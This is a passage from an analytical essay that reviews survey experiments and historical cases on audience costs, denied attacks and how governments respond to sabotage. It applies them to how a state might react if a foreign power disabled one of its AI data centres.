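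But the president who broke his word in that comparison had also threatened war, which some people dislike whether or not he means it. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the punishment for threatening force, which they call a belligerence cost, from the traditional cost of saying one thing and doing another. Their results suggested that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends on who supports the leader. A leader whose voters are mostly doves could lose support just by threatening retaliation.

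Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, questioned the evidence that voters punish empty threats because such threats damage the nation's honour. People may instead think that a leader who makes a threat and drops it is incompetent. After the takedown of a data centre, they could also see the failure to protect it as incompetence. Retaliation would not repair that failure, though a leader might hope it would distract people from it.

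A promise of restraint seems to bind leaders less than a threat. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues (2015) found that voters also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, although less than one who backs out of a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeated the experiment in summer 2021. Respondents again punished a leader who backed out of a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out. An acting state should therefore not rely much on a host leader's early promises not to retaliate.

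All of these experiments tell respondents directly about the broken threat. Snyder and Borghard doubt that real news coverage does the same, and when they examined crises since 1945, they found hardly any audience costs. Leaders seldom make clear commitments that would trap them. They hedge, and if they have to retreat, they say that circumstances have changed or that the rival has conceded something else. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information.

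Suez was a rare case of a clear ultimatum without full follow-through. In October 1956, after months of failed negotiations, Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let British and French forces occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France attacked, but stopped within a week under American financial pressure. The British public does not seem to have punished Prime Minister Anthony Eden for this, as it should have if audience costs were powerful. Just after the ceasefire, 53 per cent of British respondents agreed with his handling of the situation, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The public had never much liked the ultimatum and was relieved to see it dropped. Eden resigned in January 1957, mainly because of his health, though pressure from some hawks in his party may have contributed.

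Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders who expect severe punishment for bluffing avoid it, so the most serious audience costs never appear in the historical record. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can examine what happened to them.

The criticism does little to weaken the case for provocation. Snyder and Borghard found "plenty of evidence" that people care about national honour, whether or not their leader has made a threat. If they are right, a host leader has more to fear from public anger at the attack itself than from failing to enforce a vague red line. An acting state that checked only whether the host had threatened retaliation in advance would then miss the more important half of *A*.

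It would also have to judge how much pressure the host's leader was under. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about an imaginary country that threatened to remove an American military base by force and then did nothing. Respondents thought the leader's approval among his own people would be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made no threat. The drop was 30 points when they read that he was a dictator and 27 when they read that he had won an election, too close to tell apart.

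Ordinary Americans, then, understand that foreign leaders also have publics to worry about. Leaders in a crisis may be less likely to recognize this. According to research that Snyder and Borghard cite, Mao took all the criticism he heard from India in 1959, including press criticism, as a sign that the Indian government supported the rebels in Tibet.

### A cyberattack as a cheap response

Leaders usually have options between a strike and silence. In *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, Shandler (2026) ran a survey experiment in which people judged a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. Participants thought even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks were forceful enough to fulfill a threat of force. Shandler concludes that a leader can escape pressure by ordering a disruptive cyber operation that mostly looks tough.

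In the invented example, suppose the host could also retaliate with a small cyber operation. Its deterrent value is only 2 and the expected harm from the conflict that follows is 3, but the operation satisfies most of the public, so the political damage falls from 5 to 1.

| Response after exposure | Deterrent value | Cost of conflict | Remaining political cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
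| Small cyber operation | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Armed strike | 4 | 7 | 0 | −3 |

The leader now prefers the cyber operation. Without exposure he would still have done nothing, because the operation's downside of 3 would have outweighed its benefit of 2. Exposure has made retaliation more likely, but the availability of the cyber operation has made it milder.

This could fail for two reasons. First, Shandler's respondents were judging a leader who had to follow through on his own threat, and people whose country has just been attacked may want more than a gesture. Second, a response meant to calm the public has to be announced or leaked. Citizens of the state that interfered first would then hear that a foreign government had hacked them, and their leader would face similar pressure to retaliate.

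### Nationalist anger in China

An authoritarian leader has no election to lose, but others in the regime can remove him, and a nationalist crowd can turn against the government. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy can produce audience costs as high as those in democracies. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, give a reason to expect lower costs, which is that without a free press the public cannot reliably find out whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded or failed. China is the best-studied case, with research on both street protests and survey answers.

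On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said the bombing was a mistake caused by outdated maps, but many Chinese people did not believe this. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China over several days. The Chinese authorities allowed the protests and provided buses for students. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island on 1 April 2001 and the Chinese pilot died, the authorities instead kept students off the streets.

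In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) argued that Beijing allowed protests in 1999 and prevented them in 2001 for diplomatic reasons. Protests are dangerous for an authoritarian government because they can turn against it and become harder to stop as they grow. Accepting that risk in 1999 showed Washington that Beijing was serious and had less room to compromise. When Beijing prevented protests in 2001, it showed that it wanted a settlement and was willing to bear some resentment at home to get one.

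China did not use force in either case. In 1999 it suspended military contacts and several sets of talks with the United States, and received apologies and compensation. In 2001 it held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, until Washington sent a letter saying that it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death. Both incidents killed Chinese citizens and became public almost immediately, so they count against the idea that exposure leads directly to war.

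These two incidents are weaker evidence about a takedown. The United States could say it had intended neither, but a government that has deliberately disabled a data centre can't honestly say the same. China was also much weaker than the United States at the time, which made *C* in the inequality very large, and it may be less cautious now.

In survey experiments with Chinese citizens, Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that people disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats, even when the government did not act on them. They were also more forgiving of restraint when the government presented it as a way to win later. If people react this way outside surveys, a Chinese leader has some room to talk tough and do little, as long as he keeps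 his threats vague.

In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston examined how a leader might justify a retreat in a confrontation over the islands that China calls Diaoyu and Japan calls Senkaku. Appeals to China's identity as a peaceful nation, to the harm war would do to its economic development and to United Nations mediation all reduced public disapproval. The effect of United Nations mediation suggests that a host government would find restraint easier if an outside body offered to investigate the takedown.

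In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022), Dafoe, Weiss and two co-authors found signs among Chinese respondents that hostile incidents harden opinion. After a takedown, a Chinese leader might therefore have to calm a public that the attack had already made more hawkish. The justifications Quek and Johnston tested would then have to overcome stronger opposition than they did in the survey.

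People in China may also hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger, even in an anonymous survey. This would affect the approval percentages more than the differences between versions of a scenario, so the differences are more trustworthy. But they still measure opinions, and a government worried about unrest cares most about the few people who would protest in the streets.

### Does the public constrain the government?

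A government that buses students to a protest is using its public, but Weiss's explanation works only if the public can also constrain the government. If Beijing could turn protests on and off without risk, Washington would learn nothing from them. Because of that risk, an authoritarian government also has a reason to exaggerate how angry its people are, and foreigners can't easily check.

Democratic leaders do something similar. In 1898 British and French forces faced each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The French advance infuriated the British public, but the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible. Under pressure from hardliners in his cabinet, he made use of the public's real anger by publishing the diplomatic correspondence, which showed France that he had little room to compromise. Carter comes closer to being simply constrained by public opinion, which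 turned hawkish well before he did and helped push him towards threats he was reluctant to carry out.

Of these cases, India's border dispute with China most closely resembles a secret that later comes out. In 1958 the Indian government discovered that China was building a road through disputed mountain territory, and it demanded a withdrawal in private letters. In September 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published the first of these letters. The Indian public learned of the dispute for the first time, and there was a fierce outcry. India then moved troops forward, and in October 1962 China attacked and defeated them.

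The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that Nehru was trapped by the passions he had aroused. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he gave up the territory. Snyder and Borghard disagree, relying largely on the historian Neville Maxwell. They argue that public interest in the border had died down by the end of 1960, when Nehru decided on the forward deployments. He had wanted a hard line all along and, as the founder of independent India, had little to fear politically. On this view, publication committed him to a policy he had already chosen.

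Their reading fits the dates better, because three years passed between the disclosure and the war, and an outcry that had died down by the end of 1960 can't have forced the decision that Nehru made then. But the case doesn't show that exposure is harmless, because Nehru released the letters himself, when it suited him. A government that chooses to publish an attack has probably already decided to take a hard line. A leak or an announcement by the attacker can put the same pressure on a leader who hasn't yet decided how to respond. India had about a year to negotiate before its public was paying attention, but a host government would have no such time if the acting state announced the takedown on the day it happened.

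## What survey experiments show about denied attacks

A state that disables a foreign data centre may deny the operation even if evidence soon points to it. Past cases are a poor guide to whether such denials calm anyone, because governments choose when to issue them. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning which respondents read a denial.

Survey experiments on denied attacks have produced results that seem to conflict, much of it because the research teams varied different things and counted answers differently. Denials lowered Americans' support for retaliation when the attacker in the story was Iran or Qatar, but not when it was Russia. Cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, chose to escalate more often after deniable attacks than after undeniable ones.

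### Two tankers in the Persian Gulf

Respondents in *Denying the Obvious* (*International Organization*, 2024) read a short news story marked as fictional. In the story, warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them, and independent observers said the warships looked Iranian. Some respondents then read that Iran's foreign minister denied any involvement, while the others read that he claimed responsibility. The two versions differed only in whether the attack was nominally covert or overt.

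Respondents rated four possible responses: condemning Iran publicly, imposing sanctions, carrying out air strikes, and declaring war and invading. The researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100. Among 954 Americans surveyed in September 2022, Iran's denial lowered the average by nearly 14 points. Support for air strikes fell by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent, proportionally more than support for condemnation or sanctions. The researchers chose Iran as a hard test because few Americans trust it.

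Another 477 people received the same story with Iran replaced by Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States. The denial's effect was about 50% larger in this version.

In July 2023 another 492 people read a version of the Iran story with much stronger evidence. In this version, sailors had recognised the warships, the US government had released satellite images showing that they came from Iran, and foreign governments and journalists had evidence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The effect of the denial was less than a quarter of its size in the original story, and it fell short of the preregistered 95 per cent confidence level. An analysis that controlled for demographics did reach that level, but switching to it afterwards because it was more favourable would defeat the purpose of preregistration. The results suggest only that a denial may still help a little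 when almost nobody could honestly believe it.

To find out why denials work, the researchers also asked respondents how sure they were about who was responsible, how insulted they felt, and how much the country's reputation would suffer if it did nothing. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the denial's effect passed through each of these three routes to restraint.

| Attacker and evidence | Respondents | Fall on the 100-point scale | Through uncertainty | Through reputation | Through insult |
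|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, observers' report | 954 | Nearly 14 | 32% | 22% | 10% |
| Qatar, observers' report | 477 | About 21 | 60% | 23% | Smaller, but significant |
| Iran, strong evidence | 492 | Under 3.5 | Significant | Significant | Not significant |

Uncertainty accounts for about 4.5 points of the fall in the original Iran story and about 12.5 points in the Qatar story. That increase of 8 points is enough to explain why Qatar's denial worked better overall. People don't seem to have found an attack by Qatar much less insulting; they were readier to believe that Qatar hadn't done it. (The shares in a row shouldn't be added together, because the researchers estimated each one separately and they overlap. Someone who doubts that Iran was responsible will probably also feel less insulted by Iran.)

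These shares are less reliable than the overall effect because the researchers could randomly assign the denial but not people's doubt. They also asked people which response they favoured before asking how sure they were. Someone who had just opposed an air strike might then have reported some doubt to justify that answer, so the restraint may have led to the doubt rather than the reverse.

The researchers did not test silence or half-denials. They expected both to have less effect than a flat denial, because people may take them as a tacit admission. A government that planned to disable a data centre and then say nothing could not assume that it would get the same 14-point effect.

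### When the accused country is Russia

*The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) reports a similar experiment with a more dangerous opponent. In the scenario, Russia warns of unpredictable consequences if NATO keeps sending weapons to Ukraine. An explosion then hits a NATO base in Poland that the weapons pass through, and intelligence agencies and independent analysts name Russia as the likely culprit. Whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility made no significant difference to Americans' support for an air strike or a war against it.

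The survey did not detect an effect from the denial, though there may have been one. There is reason to expect a smaller effect than in the tanker stories, because Russia has nuclear weapons and many people may have opposed bombing it whatever it said. In the inequality *D + A > C*, the expected cost of the conflict, *C*, would then be so large that a denial would make little difference. *Denying the Obvious* makes the same prediction for attackers at least as strong as their target.

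The Russian warning may also have mattered. An explosion that follows a public threat looks like a challenge even if nobody claims it, which would weaken the reputation and insult routes. Uncertainty should still have helped, since the analysts in the story were not sure who was responsible, but by 2023 many Americans may have stopped believing Russian denials. A state that took down an AI system a week after publicly demanding its shutdown would face a similar problem. If one major power took down another's data centre, the case would resemble the Russian story more than the Qatari one, so the effect would probably be smaller than in the tanker stories.

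Pischedda and Cheon also found that people were less willing to comply with an attacker's demands when the attack was unclaimed. This affects an acting state only if it wants something further from the host. *Can You Have It Both Ways?* (2024), a later article that draws on their work, examines unclaimed terrorist attacks, cyberattacks and covert action used for coercion. Some takedowns would not be coercive in this sense, because they would disable the dangerous system directly rather than rely on the host to do it. But the acting state would usually also want the host not to restart the system, and someone would have to demand that of the host.

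### How certain and how soon

Before running the cadet experiment, Hedgecock and Sukin studied the general public. In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), they varied whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much harm it did, how certain the attribution was and how long it took. Certainty and timing mattered most. People were less eager to retaliate when the attribution was doubtful or the attack took a long time to discover, and this was true of physical attacks as well as cyber ones.

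*Denying the Obvious* points out that the accused country in the scenario made no reply, and that respondents had only a terse statement from the injured government. This is closer than the tanker stories to a takedown about which the acting state says nothing. If engineers mistake a cyber operation for a cooling fault for three weeks, the operation could benefit from both the delay and the doubt. A missile strike is immediately recognizable as an attack, although there may still be doubt about who launched it.

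*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) looked more closely at how certain people need to be about who was responsible before they support retaliation. The researchers showed 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked which course of action they preferred. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives a typical pair, in which intelligence sources are either 70 per cent certain that China attacked the United States or 40 per cent certain that the United Kingdom did. The scenarios also differed in the means of retaliation and the risk of escalation. Support for retaliation fell as the government's certainty fell, but respondents gave rivals less benefit of the doubt, which fits the larger effect of Qatar's denial.

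In these last two studies, certainty meant how sure the respondents' government or its intelligence sources said they were, whereas the tanker study measured what respondents themselves believed. This matters because a government can choose how certain to sound. A host government that wanted to avoid a conflict could say that it was still investigating and that several explanations remained possible, even if its intelligence service had identified the attacker on the first day. One that wanted to retaliate could publish all its evidence. Public doubt therefore depends partly on what the host chooses to say, and hiding an operation well mainly helps a host that already wants to show restraint.

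### Deaths, money and anger

A cyber takedown would probably kill nobody but could be very expensive. Researchers have studied how people react to the use of a computer as a weapon separately from how they react to the harm that follows. Hedgecock and Sukin cite Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's finding that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical one with the same effects.

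In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) found that this leniency toward cyberattacks ends when people die. They showed invented television news reports to people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, 1,848 of whom took part in the main experiment. In one report, unidentified attackers used a cyberattack to derail a train, killing seven passengers. In another, they attacked a railway network's computers and stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Other respondents saw reports of conventional attacks with the same outcomes. The researchers then measured support for retaliatory missile and cyber strikes.

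Deadly cyberattacks drew as much support for retaliation as conventional attacks, but cyberattacks that killed nobody drew less. After the cyber theft, support was about 0.4 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 6, than after the deadly conventional attack.

Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave varied many features of a cyberattack at once and found "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks, according to The World, a public-media news outlet. Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, and wanted harsher responses as the harm grew. They thought billions of dollars in economic damage warranted about the same retaliation as several deaths.

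The two findings are compatible, since tens of millions of dollars is a small loss compared with billions. Shutting down an AI data centre for an afternoon would cost far less than billions, but permanently destroying the equipment in a large one could cost that much, and Leal and Musgrave's result suggests that the public might then react as if people had died.

Hedgecock and Sukin disagree with both, finding high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Leal and Musgrave used a conjoint design, in which people judge attacks that differ in many respects, and this may draw attention to the amount of harm. People who read about one attack have nothing to compare it with and may simply react to having been attacked. A real public would be more like the second group, although the news would repeat the death toll or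 the cost every day.

Shandler and colleagues also measured emotions. Anger explained a good part of the demand for retaliation, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. This complicates the case for uncertainty, because people can be angry without knowing who attacked them. The researchers cite work on displaced aggression showing that people who can't identify an attacker support harsher treatment of others, including groups that only resemble the suspected one. After an unexplained attack on a data centre, some of the public might therefore turn against a disliked neighbouring country that had nothing to do with it.

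To the researchers' surprise, a control group that had seen no news report supported retaliation for an unspecified attack as strongly as people who had watched the report of the deadly conventional attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that respondents given no details imagined an attack with many deaths. If a government announces only that "an attack" has taken place, the public may therefore imagine something worse than the truth. A host government that wanted calm would do better to say early on that nobody had been hurt.

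### Proxies and the West Point cadets

A state can also distance itself from an attack by using a proxy to carry it out. Scott Williamson's *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* used three surveys to compare American reactions to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. Using a proxy had a modest effect. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary of his results, respondents blamed the sponsoring state less, but they wanted to use force against the proxy as much as they would have against the state.

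Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment with 735 cadets varied both the attacker and the type of attack. The cadets read about a small American force in Somalia that trains local units to fight piracy and terrorism. An attacker crosses the border and engages the force in either armed conflict or a cyberattack, causing casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker is the Iranian army, an insurgent group that Iran sponsors, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, which makes six versions of the story. Hackers seldom need to cross a border, so cadets who read the cyber versions may have pictured something closer to a raid.

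Each cadet chose one of eight responses. Six were an armed operation, a cyber operation or sanctions against either a state or the insurgents, and the other two were a denunciation and doing nothing. Escalation again meant moving from a cyber operation to armed force, or from targeting the proxy to targeting its sponsor.

By this count, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. When insurgents attacked, 27.5 per cent escalated, compared with 13.5 per cent when Iran's own army did. But support for the most violent response, an armed strike on Iran, was higher when the Iranian army attacked (27 per cent) than when insurgents with known ties to Iran did (7 per cent), even though 71 per cent of the cadets who read that version thought those ties were strong. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but retaliation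 less intense.

The list of responses accounts for part of the first half of this conclusion. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because the most violent option, an armed strike on Iran, only matched the original attack. A cadet who read about a cyberattack by insurgents could escalate in several ways. The researchers knew this and defended it as realistic, since real escalation also has an upper limit. They also compared the cadets' choices with the results expected from random choice.

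| Attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, random choice | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Cyber, actual choice | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Armed, random choice | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Armed, actual choice | 43% | 48% | 9% |

The cadets escalated 45 percentage points more often after a cyberattack by insurgents than after an armed attack by insurgents. If they had chosen at random from the list of responses, the gap would have been 14 points, so the list alone can't explain the whole gap.

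Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The researchers would count a cadet who always wanted an armed strike on the insurgents as escalating after a cyberattack but responding proportionally after an armed attack. If every cadet were like this, the gap would be 100 points, even though none of them wanted a different response to the two attacks. The real cadets were more flexible. Only 12 per cent answered an armed attack with a cyber operation, while about a third answered a cyberattack with armed force and others responded in kind. Still, the gap reflects both what the cadets wanted and the kind of attack they were answering.

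A simpler measure is the share of cadets who wanted any military response, armed or cyber. Replacing the armed attack with a cyberattack raised this share by about 6 percentage points, and replacing the Iranian army with its known proxy raised it by about 5. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Only replacing the army with a group that had no named sponsor made a clear difference, of about 10 points. The experiment gives good evidence that responses to deniable attacks more often go beyond the original attack, but only weak evidence that deniability makes a military response more likely.

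The evidence for milder retaliation is stronger, but much of the effect depends on having another target to retaliate against. In the full statistical model, support for an armed strike on a state was about 21 percentage points lower when the attack came from a known proxy instead of the army, and about 8 points lower when it used cyber means instead of armed force. When the insurgents had no named sponsor, 72 per cent of cadets wanted to retaliate against the group and 8 per cent against the state they suspected. If a government disabled a data centre with its own military hackers, the host would have no proxy to retaliate against, so the government might get only the smaller reduction.

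The experiment measures the effect of attacks that would be easier to deny, rather than the effect of a denial, because Iran says nothing in any version of the story. The cadets' written explanations suggest that they were thinking mostly about proportionality. Words beginning with "proport" appeared 89 times, compared with 18 for words beginning with "deter", and few cadets mentioned how their response would look to others. One who did wrote that the United States would "be seen as 'in the wrong'" if it attacked Iran without being able to prove its involvement.

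### Why the experiments disagree

The studies asked different questions about different kinds of concealment.

| Study | What it varied | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Denying the Obvious* | Denial or admission by Iran or Qatar | How strong a response people wanted | Weaker after a denial, unless the evidence was overwhelming |
| Pischedda and Cheon | Denial or admission by Russia | Support for an air strike or war | No significant difference |
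| Hedgecock and Sukin | Weapon, harm, certainty and timing | Support for retaliation | Lower when attribution was late or doubtful |
| Shandler and colleagues | Cyber or conventional attack, deadly or not | Support for military strikes | Lower after cyberattacks that killed nobody |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | Cyber or armed attack, by an army or insurgents | Response compared with the original attack | More escalation, but fewer armed strikes on the sponsor |

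The cadet experiment is the only one that seems to show that deniability is dangerous, and the only one that compares the response with the original attack. The others compare responses only with each other, so people who want sanctions after a denied attack and an air strike after an admitted one count as more restrained after the denial.

Both results can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of the public wants an armed strike after a bombing, and a third wants one after a cyberattack that does the same damage. Fewer people call for an armed strike after the cyberattack, but only their calls count as escalation, because an armed strike is a proportional response to a bombing. Someone choosing between a bomb and a cyber operation should care more about the number of armed strikes than the number of escalations, and on that measure the cadets agree with most of the public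 surveys.

This doesn't help much with the choice between a denied and an admitted operation that uses the same weapon. Only the tanker and Russian experiments tested that choice directly. They suggest that a denial helps when the attacker is weaker or friendlier and there is some doubt about the evidence, and does little otherwise.

### From survey answers to government decisions

A host state's leaders would know more than the people in these surveys. The tanker story with strong evidence comes closest to their position, and there the denial had little effect. *Denying the Obvious* argues that leaders should care about reputation and insult at least as much as the public does, so a denial could still help with them. But when the evidence was strong, the denial's effect through insult was no longer significant. In that version, once the researchers took out the effect of lower certainty,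 the rest of the denial's effect was towards escalation. This estimate was small and not significant, so it may mean nothing, but it would also fit the old worry that people who know the truth find a false denial irritating.

Because leaders respond to public opinion, a denial also affects them indirectly, but the surveys probably exaggerate this effect too. Everyone in an experiment reads about the attack, while many people miss the news of a real one. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a poll about an operation in which hackers entered US government and company networks through a software update. Only 48 per cent of Americans had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it. SolarWinds was an espionage operation, though, and a disabled data centre might attract more attention.

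Most of these respondents were Americans, and in the tanker and cadet stories the named attacker was a much weaker country than their own. *Denying the Obvious* checked whether the denial worked differently on people who were more hawkish, more nationalistic, or more trusting of other countries, the news or their own government. It found no consistent pattern and suggests that the result may therefore hold abroad. Shandler and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a survey of Americans alone would have missed their main finding. The differences between types of attack came mainly from Britain and Israel, while American respondents wanted about the same retaliation in every case.

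None of these experiments surveyed people in China. The uncertainty route depends on citizens who distrust their own government or news media and so give some credence to a foreign denial. Where the government controls most of the news, it could keep a foreign denial from spreading, or repeat it approvingly if it wanted to avoid a conflict. The government's wishes would then matter more than the wording of the denial. In a smaller host state facing the United States or China, people might think retaliation hopeless whether or not the attacker admitted the attack.

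The surveys also didn't ask about an attack on a data centre, or one meant to stop a dangerous AI system. The nearest evidence comes from Leal and Musgrave, who found that people cared less about the reason for a cyberattack than about whether it had happened. An AI emergency is an unusual reason, and people might judge such an attack more kindly if they believed the system threatened them too. But a state that denies the attack can't publicly give its reason for it.

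## How targeted governments have responded to sabotage and strikes

Unlike survey respondents, a real government must decide what to tell others about an attack as well as how to respond, and what it discloses can determine how much it has to do. Syria, Iraq, Iran and Pakistan have all faced this decision after foreign attacks, only some of which the attacker claimed.

### The attacked government's options

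A government that discovers sabotage can say nothing, call the damage an accident, admit an attack without naming anyone, complain to the attacker in private, or accuse it in public. It can also retaliate in secret while doing any of these. *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* (Baram, 2021) sorts governments' public responses into four strategies, from full concealment to public attribution. Its examples are mostly hacks, which are easier to conceal than bombings.

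A government that stays silent can avoid having to respond, as Truman did over the Soviet pilots in Korea. Baram gives other reasons for silence that have little to do with restraint. A government that pretends not to have noticed an intruder can study the intruder's methods and deceive it in turn. It may also want to avoid frightening its citizens or glorifying the attacker. A state that carried out a takedown and heard nothing from the host therefore couldn't conclude that the host had let the matter go.

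If the damage is visible, the government can blame a fault. Sommer and Baram point out in *The Blame Game* that it could do this even after a nationwide blackout. Confirmed examples are scarce because governments that do this are hiding an attack. Baram suggests the 2017 collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors, as a possible example because some experts doubted that human error alone could explain it. But the navy and a Cyber Command team found no evidence of a cyberattack, and the official explanation may be true.

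Other governments admit an attack but don't name the attacker, which leaves the public with nobody in particular to demand retaliation against. In 2018 intruders stole 1.5 million medical records from Singapore's largest healthcare provider, including the prime minister's. The head of the country's cyber agency said that this was not the work of casual hackers or criminal gangs, and that he could not reveal more because of operational security. Outside experts suspected China, and Baram thinks Singapore may also have wanted to protect its trade with that country. In August 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it had stopped a series of attacks on its aviation, energy and education sectors. It was the third such announcement of the year, and The National (2026) noted that the UAE did not disclose who was responsible.

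The Emirati statement praised the country's defences, which is a common way for Gulf governments to save face once an intrusion is public. They also play down the damage or turn attention to the intruder's wrongdoing. This works less well when hackers leak or invent information, because the government then has to answer for the content too. In 2017 hackers planted a false news story on a Qatari government website. The hack set off the deepest diplomatic crisis in the history of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Gulf monarchies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Cheap Havoc*. Several of Qatar's neighbours cut ties with it, although Qatar was the victim and said the story was fake. They had long-standing quarrels with Qatar and may have wanted a pretext. Still, if an acting state published a host's files to prove that the host's AI system was dangerous, the host would probably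 find it harder to play the incident down.

A government can protest privately to let the attacker know it has been detected without involving the public, but a public accusation has wider effects. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff treats public attribution as a way to influence how others interpret an intrusion, separate from finding out what happened. In the short term, the intruders learn that their target can see them, so they have to work out how they were caught and perhaps build new tools. Over a few years, public attribution shows which conduct a group of states finds unacceptable. In the long run, it can help form customary international law, as when Georgia called Russian intrusions a violation of its sovereignty.

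None of these purposes requires a counterattack. In September 2021 Germany accused Russian military intelligence of trying to hack its politicians before an election, and the European Union warned Moscow in support. An accusation can even replace retaliation, since naming the culprit and gathering allies is a visible response. But Egloff warns that steady accusations may give the public a distorted picture of cyber conflict and harden its hostility towards particular countries. A leader who accuses the same rival every few months might find it harder to leave the next incident unanswered.

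### Syria after al-Kibar, 2007

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli jets dropped 17 tons of explosives on a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's northeastern desert. Israeli and American intelligence had concluded that it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor of North Korean design, suited to making plutonium for bombs. President Bashar al-Assad's government always denied this, though International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors later judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

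*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reconstructed Israel's decisions about its attack on Syria's nuclear reactor from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. The Israelis believed that the less attention the attack drew, the less likely Syria would be to retaliate. Assad had hidden the reactor from the IAEA, in breach of his obligations, and would be humiliated if the world learned that he had built it and lost it. Psychologists who had profiled him for the Israeli army advised that he might let the matter drop if Israel did not corner him by taking credit. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial".

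The evidence about Israel's motive is unusually direct. Heller (2018) reported in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* that the instructions at the briefing before the mission were that nobody should attribute the operation to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war. Israel still prepared in case silence failed. The cabinet resolution mentioned the possibility of war, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert followed the raid from an underground command room that would have served as his bunker.

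In July, President George W. Bush decided that, before any strike, an envoy should give Assad an ultimatum and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council should oversee the reactor's dismantling. Olmert thought Assad would stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. A warning would also have ruled out a surprise attack. Elliott Abrams, one of Bush's advisers, asked what would then stop Assad from putting a kindergarten beside the site.

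To keep the secret afterwards, Israel briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. In Washington, Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice argued for honouring Israel's request because she wanted to protect her nuclear talks with North Korea. She won, so the silence that shielded Assad was partly due to those talks.

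Syria changed its own account of what had happened. The state news agency first said that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions on deserted land and damaged nothing. Syria also quietly protested the violation of its airspace, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building, and that he reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". His ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. Andrew Tabler, an expert on Syria who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that Syrians believed their government.

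Assad publicly admitted that Israel had attacked Syria but denied that the building had been worth attacking. He also did not mention the workers in it, at least ten of whom died. Most of the survey experiments test a different kind of deniability, in which the doubt is about who carried out the attack. A host state might do as Assad did and say that a takedown had hit an old server hall with nothing important in it, if few people knew what was running there.

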